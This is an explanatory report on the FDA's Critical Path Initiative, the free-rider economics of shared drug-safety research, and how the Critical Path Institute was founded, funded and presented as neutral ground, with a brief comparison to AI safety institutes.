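# The FDA's Critical Path Initiative and Regulators as Conveners of Drug Safety Consortia

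## What does the FDA control, and why do rival drug companies rarely share safety research?

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is the United States agency that decides which medicines companies may sell. It also oversees food safety, medical devices, cosmetics and tobacco, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Budget* (2026). In March 2004 the agency launched the Critical Path Initiative, a national strategy for changing how companies develop, test and manufacture medical products. The agency reasoned that the tools for testing products needed modernising and that this would take collective action, according to the summary on its *Critical Path Initiative* page. The Critical Path Institute (C-Path), a nonprofit in Tucson, Arizona, followed a year later. It gets competing drug companies to do safety research together while FDA scientists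 advise.

Several governments have since set up AI safety institutes, which test advanced AI models and develop testing methods. They too deal with companies that compete intensely and with tests that are still immature. Whether they could copy the drug arrangement depends on what the FDA brought to it, including a great deal of legal power.

### One drug, from animal tests to the pharmacy

Most of that power rests on one sentence of federal law, in the U.S. Code's *New drugs* section, which bars anyone from introducing a new drug into interstate commerce unless an approved application for it is in effect. This is gatekeeping power, the legal power to keep a product off the market until its maker has shown what the regulator requires. The FDA can block a drug without proving that it is dangerous, because the company has to prove that it is safe and, since Congress amended the law in 1962,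 that it works.

A company with a compound that lowers blood pressure in the laboratory next tests it in animals, generally at least two species, one of them a rodent. According to the FDA's *Drug Development and Review Definitions*, these studies measure how much of the drug enters the blood, how the body breaks it down and excretes it, and how toxic the drug and its breakdown products are. The FDA has no application to review or trial to stop at this stage, but its indirect influence is strong, because the company knows the agency will read the results and so prefers tests it already trusts. In March 2026 the FDA published draft guidance encouraging alternatives to animal tests, such as cell cultures and computer models. According to BioSpace's *FDA Policy Tracker 2026* (2026), the agency will still judge whether each alternative suits the purpose for which a company proposes it.

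To give the drug to people, the company must file an investigational new drug application (IND). It contains the animal results, manufacturing details, plans for the first trials and the qualifications of the doctors who will run them. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Investigational New Drug Application* part, the trial may begin after 30 days unless the FDA imposes a clinical hold, an order that delays a proposed trial or suspends a running one. The agency may impose a hold if subjects would face an unreasonable and significant risk, if the doctors lack the right training, or if the company has supplied too little information to assess the danger. It can do this by telephone, but it must then send the company a written explanation within 30 days. The trial cannot proceed until the agency gives notice that it may. An institutional review board, an ethics committee at the hospital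 or university, must separately ensure that participants have given informed consent.

Testing in people generally runs through three phases. Phase 1 gives the drug to about 20 to 80 patients or healthy volunteers to learn how the body handles it and what side effects appear as the dose rises. Phase 2 gathers evidence on whether the drug works, usually in no more than several hundred patients with the condition. Phase 3 enrolls several hundred to several thousand people and provides the evidence for weighing benefit against risk. In Phases 2 and 3, the FDA can also put a trial on hold if its plan is clearly too poorly designed to meet its stated aims. The agency can terminate an IND as well, normally after giving the company 30 days to respond, but at once if it finds an immediate and substantial danger. The company must send the agency a yearly report listing every participant who died,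 or who dropped out in association with an adverse event. It must also report any serious and unexpected suspected reaction within 15 days of concluding that it qualifies for reporting.

Much of what the FDA tells a company during these years is legally only advice, which the company may ignore unless a hold order comes with it, though few would want to. Karim Mikhail, who heads the FDA centre for biological products, wrote in the FDA's *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* (2026) that companies fear holds and are unsure what the agency needs for a first trial, so they routinely submit too much data and delay themselves. The FDA (2026) opened a pilot in September in which it reviews parts of an IND before the whole is ready, to try to find problems earlier. The FDA still has the 30-day review and the power to impose a hold.

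If the trials go well, the company files a new drug application. The application must contain enough information for reviewers to decide whether the drug is safe and effective for its proposed use, whether its benefits outweigh its risks, whether the label is right and whether the factory can make it consistently. Since February 2026 the FDA has by default looked for one well-controlled trial plus confirming evidence, instead of two trials. In 2025 its drug centre approved 46 novel drugs and sent 19 refusal letters covering 18 novel drugs, according to the FDA's *Advancing Health Through Innovation* (2026).

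The FDA keeps some control over a drug after approving it, though less than before. Trials of a few thousand people often miss rare side effects, or harms to types of patients the company did not enrol. The FDA can therefore require further studies from the manufacturer, and for drugs with exceptional risks it can also require guides for patients or clinicians and restrict distribution, as the Congressional Research Service's *How FDA Approves Drugs and Regulates Their Safety and Effectiveness* (2018) explains. The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which the Social Security Administration reproduces as *P.L. 75–717* (1938), also lets the agency withdraw approval when new evidence shows that the drug's safety is unproven or that substantial evidence of its effect is lacking.

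### Who pays for a better test?

The FDA uses all of these powers on one product at a time. They give a company a strong incentive to pass the existing tests but much less incentive to improve them.

Many of the improvements would be biomarkers. In *The BEST Resource* (2016), the FDA and the National Institutes of Health define a biomarker as a characteristic measured as an indicator of normal biology, disease or a response to a treatment or exposure. One example is a protein whose level in urine rises when the kidney is injured. Biomarkers are distinct from how a patient feels, functions or survives, and much of their appeal is that a good one may change while the harm is still small. The FDA groups biomarkers with animal models and methods of scoring patients' outcomes as "drug development tools", meaning methods that many drug programmes can use to produce evidence.

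The FDA's *Innovation or Stagnation* (2004), the report that opened the Critical Path Initiative, cites one pharmaceutical company's estimate that it lost more than $2 billion over a decade on drugs that failed in trials because of liver damage. A test that exposed such drugs earlier would have saved the company some of that money. Why, then, would a company not pay for one?

Suppose ten drug companies all worry about kidney damage from their drugs. Validating a new urine test, which means proving that it reliably detects the damage, would cost $30 million. If the FDA accepted the test, each company would save $8 million by abandoning some drugs sooner. The companies put the chance of acceptance at one half.

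A company acting alone would spend $30 million for an expected saving of $4 million, so it does nothing. If all ten companies split the cost, each would pay $3 million and come out $1 million ahead on average. The free-rider problem is that a company that stays out while the other nine go ahead pays nothing and still expects to save $4 million, because everyone can use an accepted test. If two companies stay out, the remaining eight just about break even, at $3.75 million each. If a third leaves, the remaining seven would each pay about $4.3 million for an expected saving of $4 million, so the project would not go ahead.

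The FDA's likely answer changes these sums a good deal, even with the cost and the savings held fixed:

| Chance that the FDA accepts the test | Expected saving per company | Expected saving for all ten | Fewest companies that can cover the $30 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $2.4 million | $24 million | No group is large enough |
| 50% | $4 million | $40 million | Eight |
| 90% | $7.2 million | $72 million | Five |

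At 30%, the companies are right not to fund the research, even if they trust each other completely, but at 90%, five of them can cover the cost. A regulator might move them from the first row to the last by telling them early what evidence it would accept, without paying for any of the research itself. Free riding would still be a problem, because even in the last row a company does better by letting others pay.

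The example simplifies real cases by assuming that half a validation study is worth nothing, which is roughly true of a test that the FDA either accepts or does not. The blog Healthcare Economist distinguishes shared goods of this kind, which appear only once contributions reach a certain total, from those that grow with every dollar. A threshold gives companies a reason to stay, because when exactly eight have joined, any one that left would end the project and lose its own small gain. The companies can then argue for years over which two get to sit out. The example also ignores rivalry, since a company that pays for a test its competitors can use lowers their costs along with its own.

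The same post quotes research by Katalin Bognar and colleagues (2017) on a related problem, the quality of the stand-in measures that companies use to show that a drug works. They found that private incentives to invest in better measures are inefficiently low, because manufacturers share the return with the insurers and governments that pay for the drugs. In the example, part of the return goes to competitors instead, but the result is the same kind of underinvestment.

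Companies describe something close to the invented case. The Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy's *Advancing Biomarker Utilization in Regulatory Review* (2026), a preliminary policy plan based on interviews and meetings with industry and regulators, found that companies that move first may pay for evidence that benefits many drug programmes. Companies also struggled to work out what evidence the FDA needed and when they had enough. Regulators disputed part of this, saying that different decisions about similar biomarkers may reflect real differences in the disease, the drug or the risk of being wrong, rather than inconsistent reviewers. Both accounts can be true, and either way a company deciding whether to spend $30 million has to guess what evidence the FDA will accept.

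A cheaper option is for a company to use a new biomarker in the application for its own drug, argue for it with that drug's reviewers, and keep most of the evidence to itself. The FDA learns something and the company may get its drug approved, but the next company that wants to use the biomarker starts almost from the beginning.

### Why failures stay secret

Money is only part of the problem. To find out whether a marker detects kidney damage, researchers need compounds that damage kidneys. Many of the best examples are drugs that companies abandoned for that reason, and the records on those drugs are in the companies' archives.

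Companies have reasons to keep safety findings to themselves. A failed compound is a trade secret of some value, since it shows which chemical families a company has explored and would save a competitor from the same mistake. Companies also worry about liability, because an internal finding that a drug harmed the liver could come up in court if the company sells a related drug. Under the IND rules, a company that submits a safety report to the FDA may deny that the report is an admission that the drug caused the harm, but this protection does not cover what the company tells a rival through a shared database. Lawyers also worry that meetings between competitors will look like collusion under antitrust law. Industry participants told the Duke-Margolis Institute of further obstacles, including privacy rules, disputes over who owns the data, and consent forms that limit what a company may do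 with patients' results.

The FDA differs from the companies it regulates because all of them have to report to it. A company that withdraws an IND for safety reasons must promptly tell the agency, its own investigators and the ethics committees, but it need not tell its competitors. In its 2004 report, the FDA therefore described itself as holding "the only broad, cross-cutting knowledge" of how certain products fail. The FDA used this broad access in January 2026. Earlier reviews had found too few cases to settle whether GLP-1 drugs, which treat diabetes and obesity, raise the risk of suicidal thoughts. The agency combined more than 90 trials covering nearly 108,000 patients, found no increased risk, and asked Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk to remove the warnings from their labels, BioSpace reported.

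The FDA, however, cannot share most of what it knows. The Congressional Research Service's *Finding Medical Device and Drug Approval Information Through the FDA Databases* notes that regulations restrict the agency's disclosure of commercially confidential information. Reviewers draw on their experience with other companies when they advise one, but they may not reveal any company's data. Since September 2025 the FDA has published its refusal letters, which makes some information public, but the letters cover only drugs that reached a marketing application, and most drugs that fail do so earlier, in trials. The FDA's own information is also incomplete. If a company drops a compound after animal tests, before filing an IND, the FDA has no application from which to learn about it, and those compounds may be some of the most useful for research on toxicity.

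### Research that rivals agree to share

Companies usually get around these obstacles by agreeing on an area in which they will not compete. Work in this area, called precompetitive research, develops methods or knowledge that every firm needs. Safety testing is an obvious candidate. In *Public-private partnerships as driving forces in the quest for innovative medicines* (2013), Goldman, Compton and Mittleman called late failures a concern that patients, industry and regulators share. They had an interest in the matter, since each of them ran such a partnership, Compton as head of C-Path. Companies can also agree to change what counts as precompetitive. Goldman and colleagues described a European programme on antibiotics, where companies saw too little profit, that extended sharing as far as late-stage trials of actual products.

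Companies that want to work this way usually form a consortium, a group that usually includes competitors and does agreed research under a shared legal contract. The contract sets out who pays, who sees which data and who may use the results. Many consortia also rely on a neutral convener, an organisation that sells no competing product. It brings rivals and regulators together, holds the shared data and runs the project. A company that would never give its failed compounds to a competitor may give them to a neutral convener.

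The FDA brought companies together on a trial even before the Critical Path Initiative. Makers of digital mammography machines believed their images were more accurate than film, but showing this required about 40,000 patients, more than any one company could manage. The FDA proposed that four companies each study 10,000 patients under a common protocol. The National Cancer Institute, a government research body, agreed to conduct the study and shared the cost with the companies. Researchers could then pool the results to test whether digital images were more accurate than film, while each company kept the use of the results for its own machine.

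That last provision removed much of the temptation to free-ride, since a company that stayed out would have had no data on its own product. A shared safety test offers no such private benefit, so it is harder to get companies to cooperate on one. Even in the easier case, it is difficult to say what persuaded the companies. Any competent research body could have seen that four trials of 10,000 add up to one of 40,000. But only the FDA would later rule on the companies' claims, and it would presumably accept a design that it had proposed itself. This leaves open what a regulator adds when it brings rivals together, and whether a body without the FDA's powers, as an AI safety institute might be, could add the same.

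## What did the FDA's 2004 Critical Path report say was wrong?

*Innovation or Stagnation*, the FDA's report of March 2004, described a "pipeline problem". Regulators around the world had received fewer applications for new kinds of drug since 2000, even though researchers had sequenced the human genome that year and spending on medical research was still growing. The FDA traced the problem to the later part of a drug's development, between choosing a promising compound and launching the drug. It called this stage the critical path.

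### The numbers behind the alarm

The report's best-known figure is the FDA's estimate that a compound entering Phase 1 had an 8% chance of reaching the market, compared with a historical rate of about 14%. Both numbers came from a 2003 article in the business journal *In Vivo*. The FDA also cited a statistical handbook's claim that a drug entering Phase 1 in 2000 was no more likely to succeed than one entering in 1985. It linked the two claims with "in other words", but a lack of improvement since 1985 is not the same as a steep fall. The 8% was also a projection, because nobody could yet know how the drugs then entering trials would turn out.

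The FDA reported that bringing one drug to market cost between $0.8 billion and $1.7 billion, and that the cost had risen by 55% in five years. According to Mahajan and Gupta (2010), in *Food and drug administration's critical path initiative and innovations in drug development*, the increase was calculated by comparing the cost in 1995–2000, $1.1 billion, with the cost in 2000–2002, $1.7 billion. Discovery costs had barely changed, so nearly all of the increase came on the critical path.

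The cost of an approved drug includes the cost of the failures, so it rises when the success rate falls. A company must put about seven compounds into Phase 1 to get one approval at a 14% success rate, and twelve or thirteen at 8%. The lower success rate could therefore account for most of the rise in cost even if no single trial became more expensive.

The timing of a drug's failure also affects its cost. The FDA cited a Boston Consulting Group estimate that predicting failures 10% better before clinical trials could save $100 million per drug. One company lost more than $2 billion on drugs that failed because of liver damage, which it found only after paying for trials in people.

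### Safety, medical utility and manufacturing

The FDA divided the critical path into three "dimensions" that a company has to work on together. The company must show that the product is safe and that it has medical utility, meaning that it benefits patients. It must also manage industrialisation, which means turning a laboratory compound into a product that a factory can make in quantity and to a consistent standard.

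The FDA complained that most safety tests were decades old. Animal studies had a good record of protecting volunteers in first trials, but they could miss the particular problem that later stopped a drug. They also raised false alarms, which may have led companies to drop good compounds. As an example of what better tools could do, the FDA said its recommendations on using human cell lines to study how the body breaks down a drug had made failures from drug interactions far less likely. It had also worked with industry and scientific groups to help establish a cancer test in genetically modified mice, which cost a third as much as the traditional study and used half the animals.

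Animal models predicted medical utility poorly for many diseases, and companies had to risk large trials to learn whether a drug worked. On industrialisation, the FDA accepted a little of the blame, because manufacturers had been slow to adopt modern production methods partly out of worry about how regulators would respond.

The FDA's general explanation was that applied science had fallen behind basic science. Genomics and computing had improved discovery, but companies still evaluated the resulting compounds with "the tools and concepts of the last century". Governments had begun to pay for translational research, which moves discoveries from the laboratory into early tests in patients. The FDA argued that some of this money would be wasted without research on the methods of development as well.

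Some people had proposed simply lowering the safety standards. The FDA rejected this, but it conceded that imprecise tests lead regulators to set conservative standards, because they have to allow for what the tests might miss. Better tests would therefore let the agency set less conservative standards without accepting more risk. This idea had political appeal for an agency that one side accused of stifling innovation and the other of laxity. Woodcock and Woosley (2008), in *The FDA Critical Path Initiative and Its Influence on New Drug Development*, described better science as the best way to satisfy most parties to that dispute. Neither was a neutral observer, since Janet Woodcock directed the initiative at the FDA and Raymond Woosley was president of the Critical Path Institute.

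### What the FDA could see

The FDA's first argument for leading the work was that its reviewers saw failures across companies. They could notice when several companies had hit the same obstacle and tell the field about it without naming any of them.

The agency also set the standards, so a method it endorsed was worth adopting. As evidence, the FDA pointed to its guidance documents, which set out what it expects in a given area. Medical devices in areas with guidance were almost twice as likely to win approval after the first review, and took a third less time. The comparison probably overstates the effect of guidance, because the FDA would find it easier to write guidance for types of device it already understood well.

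The report's strongest example was HIV. Trials that wait for patients to fall ill or die take years. A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that stands in for such an outcome, and the candidates for HIV were the count of CD4 cells (the immune cells that the virus destroys) and later the amount of virus in the blood. Before a regulator can accept a surrogate, it needs evidence that drugs which improve the measurement also help patients, and one company's trials of one drug provide little such evidence. The FDA brought together the holders of the data, analysed it with industry and academic scientists, and advised on trial design. Once it accepted the two measures, some drugs went from first use in people to the market in as little as three and a half years.

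The digital mammography trial, which the FDA had split among four manufacturers, collected new data. When the report came out, the trial had enrolled all its patients and was in its one-year follow-up, so it was evidence that rivals would share a study but had not yet answered the medical question. In the HIV case, the FDA persuaded companies to pool data they already had, which is closer to what research on drug toxicity would need. But the FDA did not explain how it persuaded them, and an epidemic gave everyone a reason to hurry that a better test for kidney damage would not.

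The FDA's claim to unique knowledge also deserves some skepticism. *What Ever Happened to Critical Path* (Pharmaceutical Executive, 2006) reports that when the agency surveyed its medical officers to learn which biomarkers reviewers had accepted as surrogate endpoints, it found that nobody had kept a central record and that staff disagreed about what the term meant. Woodcock and Woosley wrote that the FDA held the world's largest collection of animal results with matching human trial data, but that most of it was usable only as a record of the drug it came from. The agency was right that nobody else had this information, but much of its advantage at the time depended on what individual reviewers remembered.

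### A slow start

The FDA promised to lead the development of a national Critical Path Opportunities List "in the months ahead", after consulting widely. More than 100 groups sent comments. Then the painkiller Vioxx came off the market, and the agency faced questions about whether it had grown too close to industry. Milne and Kaitin (2005), in *Down the Critical Path*, wrote that the FDA had put the initiative aside, that the list was at least six months late and that companies' support was understandably lukewarm. They asked whether the agency was "willing to lead, or only cheerlead". They also noted that Congress was unlikely to fund the initiative until there was a programme, and that the FDA had little money to build one.

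In January 2006 the trade magazine Pharmaceutical Executive complained that there had been "seemingly nothing" after the fanfare of 2004, though it also noted a recent run of announcements. Woodcock, then the FDA's deputy commissioner for operations, replied that the agency had spent the time talking with companies and others about how to share data without giving up intellectual property. "It involves a lot of lawyers and signing papers and agreements," she told the magazine, and people had to settle who would benefit if a project discovered something.

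One project of the time supports her view. Because some drugs disturb the heart's rhythm, the FDA wanted companies to submit full electrocardiogram recordings, not just summaries, to a shared database that an outside firm had built. Researchers at Duke University hoped to study the recordings, but companies objected to letting anyone outside the FDA see them. At a meeting in October 2005, companies seemed reluctant to share even the data from patients on placebo. By 2008, according to Woodcock and Woosley, the database held more than 500,000 recordings and Duke had an agreement to work on them. Reaching agreement took years even though the data had fairly little commercial value, and companies would probably guard data on their failed drugs more closely.

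The list came out in March 2006, two years after the report, in the FDA's *Critical Path Opportunities Report & List* (2006). It named 76 projects in six areas:

- better evaluation tools, above all biomarkers
- more efficient clinical trials
- bioinformatics, the use of computing to analyse biological data
- manufacturing
- urgent public health needs, such as countermeasures against bioterrorism
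- groups at particular risk, such as children

The FDA reported that the people it consulted agreed with its diagnosis and considered the first two areas the most important. They were not a random sample, and many stood to gain from the research. The Gray Sheet's *Critical Path opportunities list* highlighted specific projects, including surrogate outcomes for trials of drug-coated stents and computer models to predict the effects of implants before human testing.

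The 76 projects were suggestions. Andrew von Eschenbach, the acting commissioner, said the initiative would need "an unprecedented sharing of information within the private sector", BioWorld reported. In December the FDA published *Critical Path Opportunities Initiated During 2006*, which described more than 40 projects under way with its participation, including one in which the Critical Path Institute and 15 drug companies were testing each other's markers of toxicity. The FDA gave no firm timelines, and its staff could work on the projects only when this did not take away from reviewing applications.

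Congress did not fund the initiative directly until 2008, according to the FDA's *Critical Path Initiative 2009*, and more than 50 projects shared the money. The FDA's *Paving the Pathway for Innovation* gives the sum as $7.5 million, of which more than $3.5 million went to outside contractors. The newsletter FDAnews instead described the $7.5 million as an increase on top of the previous year's $5 million, which would bring the total to $12.5 million. Even on the larger figure, the average project received less than $250,000. That is within the range of one year's grant under the FDA's older programme for rare-disease products, which paid $150,000 to $300,000 a year for up to three years. In 2004 the FDA had cited that programme as proof that small, well-aimed sums could work, because 36 of the products it supported had been approved since 1989.

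### Was drug development stagnating?

The number of new drugs has since recovered. The FDA approved 21 novel drugs in 2003, and Woodcock and Woosley reported that launches worldwide hit a 20-year low in 2004. From 2021 to 2025 the FDA's drug centre approved 50, 37, 55, 50 and 46, an average of about 48 a year, according to SCI's *The FDA approved these 46 new drugs in 2025*. It had approved another 40 by 11 September 2026, according to the FDA's *Novel Drug Approvals for 2026* (2026). The recent average is more than double the 2003 figure, but this comparison exaggerates the recovery because 2003 was near the bottom of the usual range of 20 to 40 in the preceding 14 years. The average since 2007 is 38 a year, according to the FDA, which is near the top of that older range.

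Success rates did not recover in the same way. In *Need for NAMs*, Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues (2026) collected 60 estimates of the share of drugs that fail between Phase 1 and approval, taken from 25 publications. (NAMs are "new approach methodologies", ways of testing drugs without animals.) The table converts their failure rates into success rates.

| Decade | Average success rate from Phase 1 to market | Lowest and highest estimates |
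|---|---|---|
| 1960s (from 1963) | 10.3% | 1.8% to 23% |
| 1970s | 19.2% | 10.7% to 30% |
| 1980s | 20.5% | 15.2% to 31.2% |
| 1990s | 11.9% | 2.4% to 19% |
| 2000s | 9.3% | 5% to 13.8% |
| 2010s (to 2017) | 9.2% | 6% to 21.7% |

On these figures, the FDA was right that the odds had fallen. They roughly halved between the 1980s and the 2000s, and they stayed down. But drugs in the 1960s did about as badly as drugs in the 2000s, so the FDA's "historical" 14% was not a steady norm.

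The right-hand column is a reason for caution about all such numbers, including the FDA's. Two analysts using different databases could have arrived at 8% and nearly 14% for the same decade. Wong, Siah and Lo (2018) warned in *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* that earlier estimates rested on fairly small samples from industry-curated databases, with a risk of selection bias. Filipova and colleagues averaged overlapping studies without weighting them by size, and many of the early studies covered fewer than 100 compounds. Several of the team also belong to organisations that promote or develop alternatives to animal testing, so they have an interest in finding that current tests fail. Still, the low rate since 2000 is hard to dismiss. *Advancing Public Health Using Regulatory Science to Enhance Development and Regulation*, by scientists at the FDA's biologics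 centre, cited a separate study that put the rate at 9.6% for 2006 to 2015.

Approvals can double while the odds of success stay flat if companies test more drugs. At an 8% success rate, 21 approvals take roughly 260 compounds entering Phase 1, and at 9%, 48 approvals take about 530. The real relationship is looser because drugs spend years in trials, but a rise in approvals does not necessarily mean that drug development tools have improved.

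The initiative can't be credited with the recovery in approvals or blamed for the flat success rate. Filipova and colleagues put the average time to develop a drug at more than 13 years, so a compound that a company picked when the FDA's report came out would typically have reached the market in about 2017, when their data end. Most of the drugs approved in the first years of the recovery were in development before the initiative existed. Other things also changed, including trial designs, the standard treatments that new drugs compete with, and the use of genetic information to choose patients. There is no comparison group of drugs developed without the initiative.

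The success rate is also a poor measure of what the FDA was trying to do. The agency argued that "early failures are efficient failures", because they free up money for better candidates. If a new marker shows in Phase 1 rather than Phase 3 that a drug is toxic, the company saves a lot of money and fewer patients are harmed, but the success rate stays the same because the drug still fails.

### Other explanations

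Many people agreed that there was a slowdown but disagreed about the cause. Woodcock and Woosley acknowledged that many in drug development thought genomics and the other new technologies were not yet mature enough, in which case the answer was mostly to wait. Others blamed companies' business decisions or regulation. Woodcock and Woosley's own account gives some support to blaming regulation. From the mid-1980s, regulators came to expect data on doses, women, patients with weak kidneys or livers, and interactions between drugs, which made development programmes much larger. Woodcock and Woosley regarded this as an advance, but it is also a straightforward reason for higher costs.

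*Managing risks in drug discovery* lists further causes. One is what Scannell and colleagues called the "better than the Beatles" problem, that a new drug has to improve on every good old drug still for sale. Another is that regulators became more cautious after safety scandals, and in 2008 the FDA began to ask for long trials of heart safety for every new diabetes drug. A third is poor target validation, where companies did not properly check whether the molecule a drug acts on drives the disease. This is a problem for the FDA's account because companies choose a target before the critical path begins, and a better toxicity test will not make a drug work if its target is wrong.

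The FDA seems to have been right that a lack of predictive models and biomarkers causes drugs to fail, but to have given this cause more weight than the evidence supported, particularly for drugs that fail because they do not work. Filipova and colleagues found that companies attributed about 77% of failures to biological causes, chiefly safety problems and lack of effect, and the rest to commercial, undisclosed or other reasons. This counts against business decisions explaining most failures, but the 77% does not separate drugs that had the wrong target from drugs that were tested in a misleading animal model. *Managing risks in drug discovery* does include a lack of predictive models and biomarkers in its list of causes. The FDA's case was stronger for safety, because the same kinds of damage, to the liver or the kidney, recur across drugs with different targets.

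Woodcock and Woosley also explained why the tools had lagged, and their explanation holds whichever cause of failure matters most. They wrote that "no one is charged" with improving the tools. The National Institutes of Health, which fund most academic medical research in the United States, concentrated on basic science, so universities did too. Companies worked on their own products. The FDA had neither the mandate nor the budget to do the research, which needed more disciplines and more data than any single laboratory or company had.

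## How was the Critical Path Institute founded, funded and kept neutral?

No one was responsible for improving the tools for testing drugs, so anyone who could raise the money could take on the job. Raymond Woosley, a clinical pharmacologist who ran the University of Arizona's health sciences centre, had begun planning an organisation to do it before the FDA published its 2004 report. He had worked for a drug company before he trained as a doctor. A government-funded trial that he helped to lead in 1987 shaped his thinking about safety. It tested whether drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats would prevent sudden death, and the investigators had to stop early because the drugs were causing sudden deaths. Woosley then spent fifteen years studying side effects, according to *'Cowboy spirit' inspires C-Path director* (2005), published by the Flinn Foundation, an Arizona charity that had recently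 given his new institute a grant.

### A dinner and a draft

Over dinner in late summer 2003, Woosley and a few friends outlined an organisation that would do precompetitive work and let everyone use the results. One of them, Jeff Jacob, wrote the business plan and later spent days walking the halls of the FDA looking for projects, according to Kirkpatrick's *Critical Path Institute*, a profile for the magazine BizTucson.

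Janet Woodcock, a friend of Woosley's at the FDA, then sent him an early draft of the agency's report. Woosley proposed to Lester Crawford, who headed the FDA, a neutral organisation where the agency, academic scientists and drug companies could meet. Crawford had spent many years on the food side of the agency and likened the idea to the National Center for Food Safety and Technology, where FDA scientists, academics and food companies already did joint research. The FDA therefore had a working model, though food companies probably had less valuable secrets to protect than drug companies did.

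The FDA and the University of Arizona planned the new body with SRI International, a nonprofit research organisation in California. They first called it the Institute for Global Pharmaceutical Development, according to the trade publication Pink Sheet's *FDA Planning "Institute For Global Pharmaceutical Development" Consortium*. Woosley recalled in BizTucson's *Critical Path Institute* that some people wanted to put it in California, and that others in Washington warned him it would never survive so far from the capital. It stayed in Tucson, at first within the university. Federal registration data in HigherGov's *The Critical Path Institute* list its founding date as 3 December 2004, but C-Path counts its anniversaries from 2005, when it had six employees.

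### What the FDA signed

Woosley signed a memorandum of understanding with the FDA on 14 September 2005, and Woodcock signed for the agency on 17 October. Under the memorandum, which the FDA published as MOU 225-05-8000, the two sides would develop training programmes and applied research on subjects such as imaging, biomarkers and clinical trial design. Each side agreed to appoint representatives, pay its own costs of attending meetings and review the arrangement at least once a year. The memorandum ran for five years, and either side could end it on 30 days' notice.

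It committed them to little else, since it created no binding obligations and everything under it depended on the staff and money available. The FDA promised no funds, no access to its files and no favourable treatment for any test C-Path might produce. Each project would need its own formal agreement. Douglas Throckmorton, a senior official in the FDA's drug centre, told Pharmaceutical Executive that the agency could contribute neither funds nor staff to such work.

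The document still showed companies that the FDA was involved, because the agency's deputy commissioner had signed it. Woosley told VUMC News' *The critical path* (2005) that companies were "afraid to innovate because they're afraid the FDA might not accept the change". If he was right, a tiny nonprofit in Arizona could offer them little of value without the FDA's visible involvement.

The memorandum describes C-Path as a "neutral ground" on which academia, industry and government could test ideas for better drug development. The phrase appears once, in the background section, and nobody defined it. It seems to have meant a meeting place that belonged to none of the parties. It did not set a standard of independence, because the memorandum had no rules about who could fund C-Path, sit on its board or hold the data. The people involved were not outsiders either, since the scientists SRI contributed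 had long experience of developing drugs for commercial manufacture, and the FDA was itself one of the parties that were supposed to meet there.

### Arizona pays first

The FDA had promised C-Path no money, so the institute had to raise its own. By August 2005 it had raised $10 million in community support, according to the Flinn Foundation, which gave $1.25 million of it. The city of Tucson and Pima County pledged $1.87 million each, the state of Arizona gave $400,000, and private donors gave $3.5 million. These sums total about $8.9 million, and contributions from the University of Arizona, SRI and the FDA may account for the rest. C-Path's *Annual Reports* page describes the Arizona money as a five-year commitment of more than $10 million, and says Science Foundation Arizona later awarded over $14 million of state science funding. The institute also won federal grants, including $4 million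 from the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality for a centre it ran with the university, the Arizona Daily Star reported.

Woosley said in 2005 that most contributors gave because they or a relative had needed a medicine that was unavailable or unaffordable. He later claimed that C-Path had also helped the region's economy, telling the Arizona Daily Star that the drug company Roche had kept Ventana, a firm it had bought, in Tucson because of C-Path. Such donors were nearly ideal for an organisation trying to look neutral, because a donor like Pima County had no reason to care which company's kidney test worked better.

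They also allowed C-Path to refuse money from drug companies, as it still did in December 2007. In Cardiology Today's *Woosley aims to fix problems in the drug development process* (2007), Woosley said that if companies funded the institute, "the FDA wouldn't be able to work with us the same way". His stated worry was more about the FDA's position than about companies distorting the science. The agency had good reason to be careful. Critics were calling it too close to industry after the Vioxx affair, and in October 2006 Crawford, who had welcomed Woosley's idea, pleaded guilty to charges that, while commissioner, he had owned stock in companies the FDA regulated.

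Companies did contribute in other ways. They did the testing for C-Path's first consortium in their own laboratories, and the time this took was worth a good deal of money.

### Company money, on a condition

In September 2007 Congress passed a broader drug-safety law that added section 566 to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The section, titled *Critical Path Public-Private Partnerships* in the U.S. Code, lets the FDA enter collaborative agreements with universities and tax-exempt nonprofits to carry out the Critical Path Initiative. A partner must have expertise in biomedical science and show that it can build consortia and raise money from governments, foundations and individuals. Representative Gabrielle Giffords of Arizona sponsored the legislation, and Woosley counted getting it passed among his main achievements. C-Path thus helped pass the law under which the FDA could fund it.

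The section also bars a partner from accepting funding for a partnership project from any organisation that makes or distributes products the FDA regulates, unless the partner assures the FDA in their agreement that no source of funding will influence the results. C-Path was refusing such funding, but Congress did not require partners to do so.

The same section authorised $5 million for 2008, unspecified sums for the next four years, and then $6 million a year until 2022. (An authorisation permits Congress to provide money but does not provide any.) In December 2022 Congress tried to extend the $6 million a year to 2027, but its amendment was written to replace a figure that another act had already changed that month, so the Code's editors could not apply it. As printed, the section authorises nothing after 23 December 2022. The error seems to have had no practical effect, since the FDA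 has continued to pay C-Path far more than $6 million a year.

By 2010 C-Path was taking company money. *Why Medical Product Development Has Special Requirements* (Woosley, 2010), a set of presentation slides, listed 28 major drug companies among the participants in its consortia. One slide, headed "C-Path's Neutral Funding", showed the regulated industry paying "consortia fees for research" alongside grants from federal agencies and foundations, so companies were not yet paying for the institute itself.

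Woosley's successor as chief executive, Carolyn Compton, removed that limit. Within six months she had changed the rules so that fees from large drug companies could also cover C-Path's overhead, because government funding was drying up, according to the Pink Sheet's *Critical Path Institute's New Business Model*. This gave the whole institute a reason to keep those companies happy, since a company's departure could now affect its general operations as well as a single study, such as one on liver markers. C-Path later described its revenue as roughly one-third federal grants, one-third private foundation money and one-third industry membership fees.

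### The FDA becomes the largest funder

Government funding resumed, mostly from the FDA. In September 2014 the agency began funding C-Path through a cooperative agreement, a federal grant under which the agency takes a substantial part in the funded work. The first award was $2.1 million, and the total had reached $97.8 million when the agreement's first ten years ended in August 2024, according to HigherGov's *U18FD005320*, an entry in a database of federal awards. HigherGov traces about $80 million of the total to particular accounts. Three-quarters of that $80 million came from the FDA's salaries and expenses budget, and most of the rest came from the National Institutes of Health and a fund Congress created for FDA innovation.

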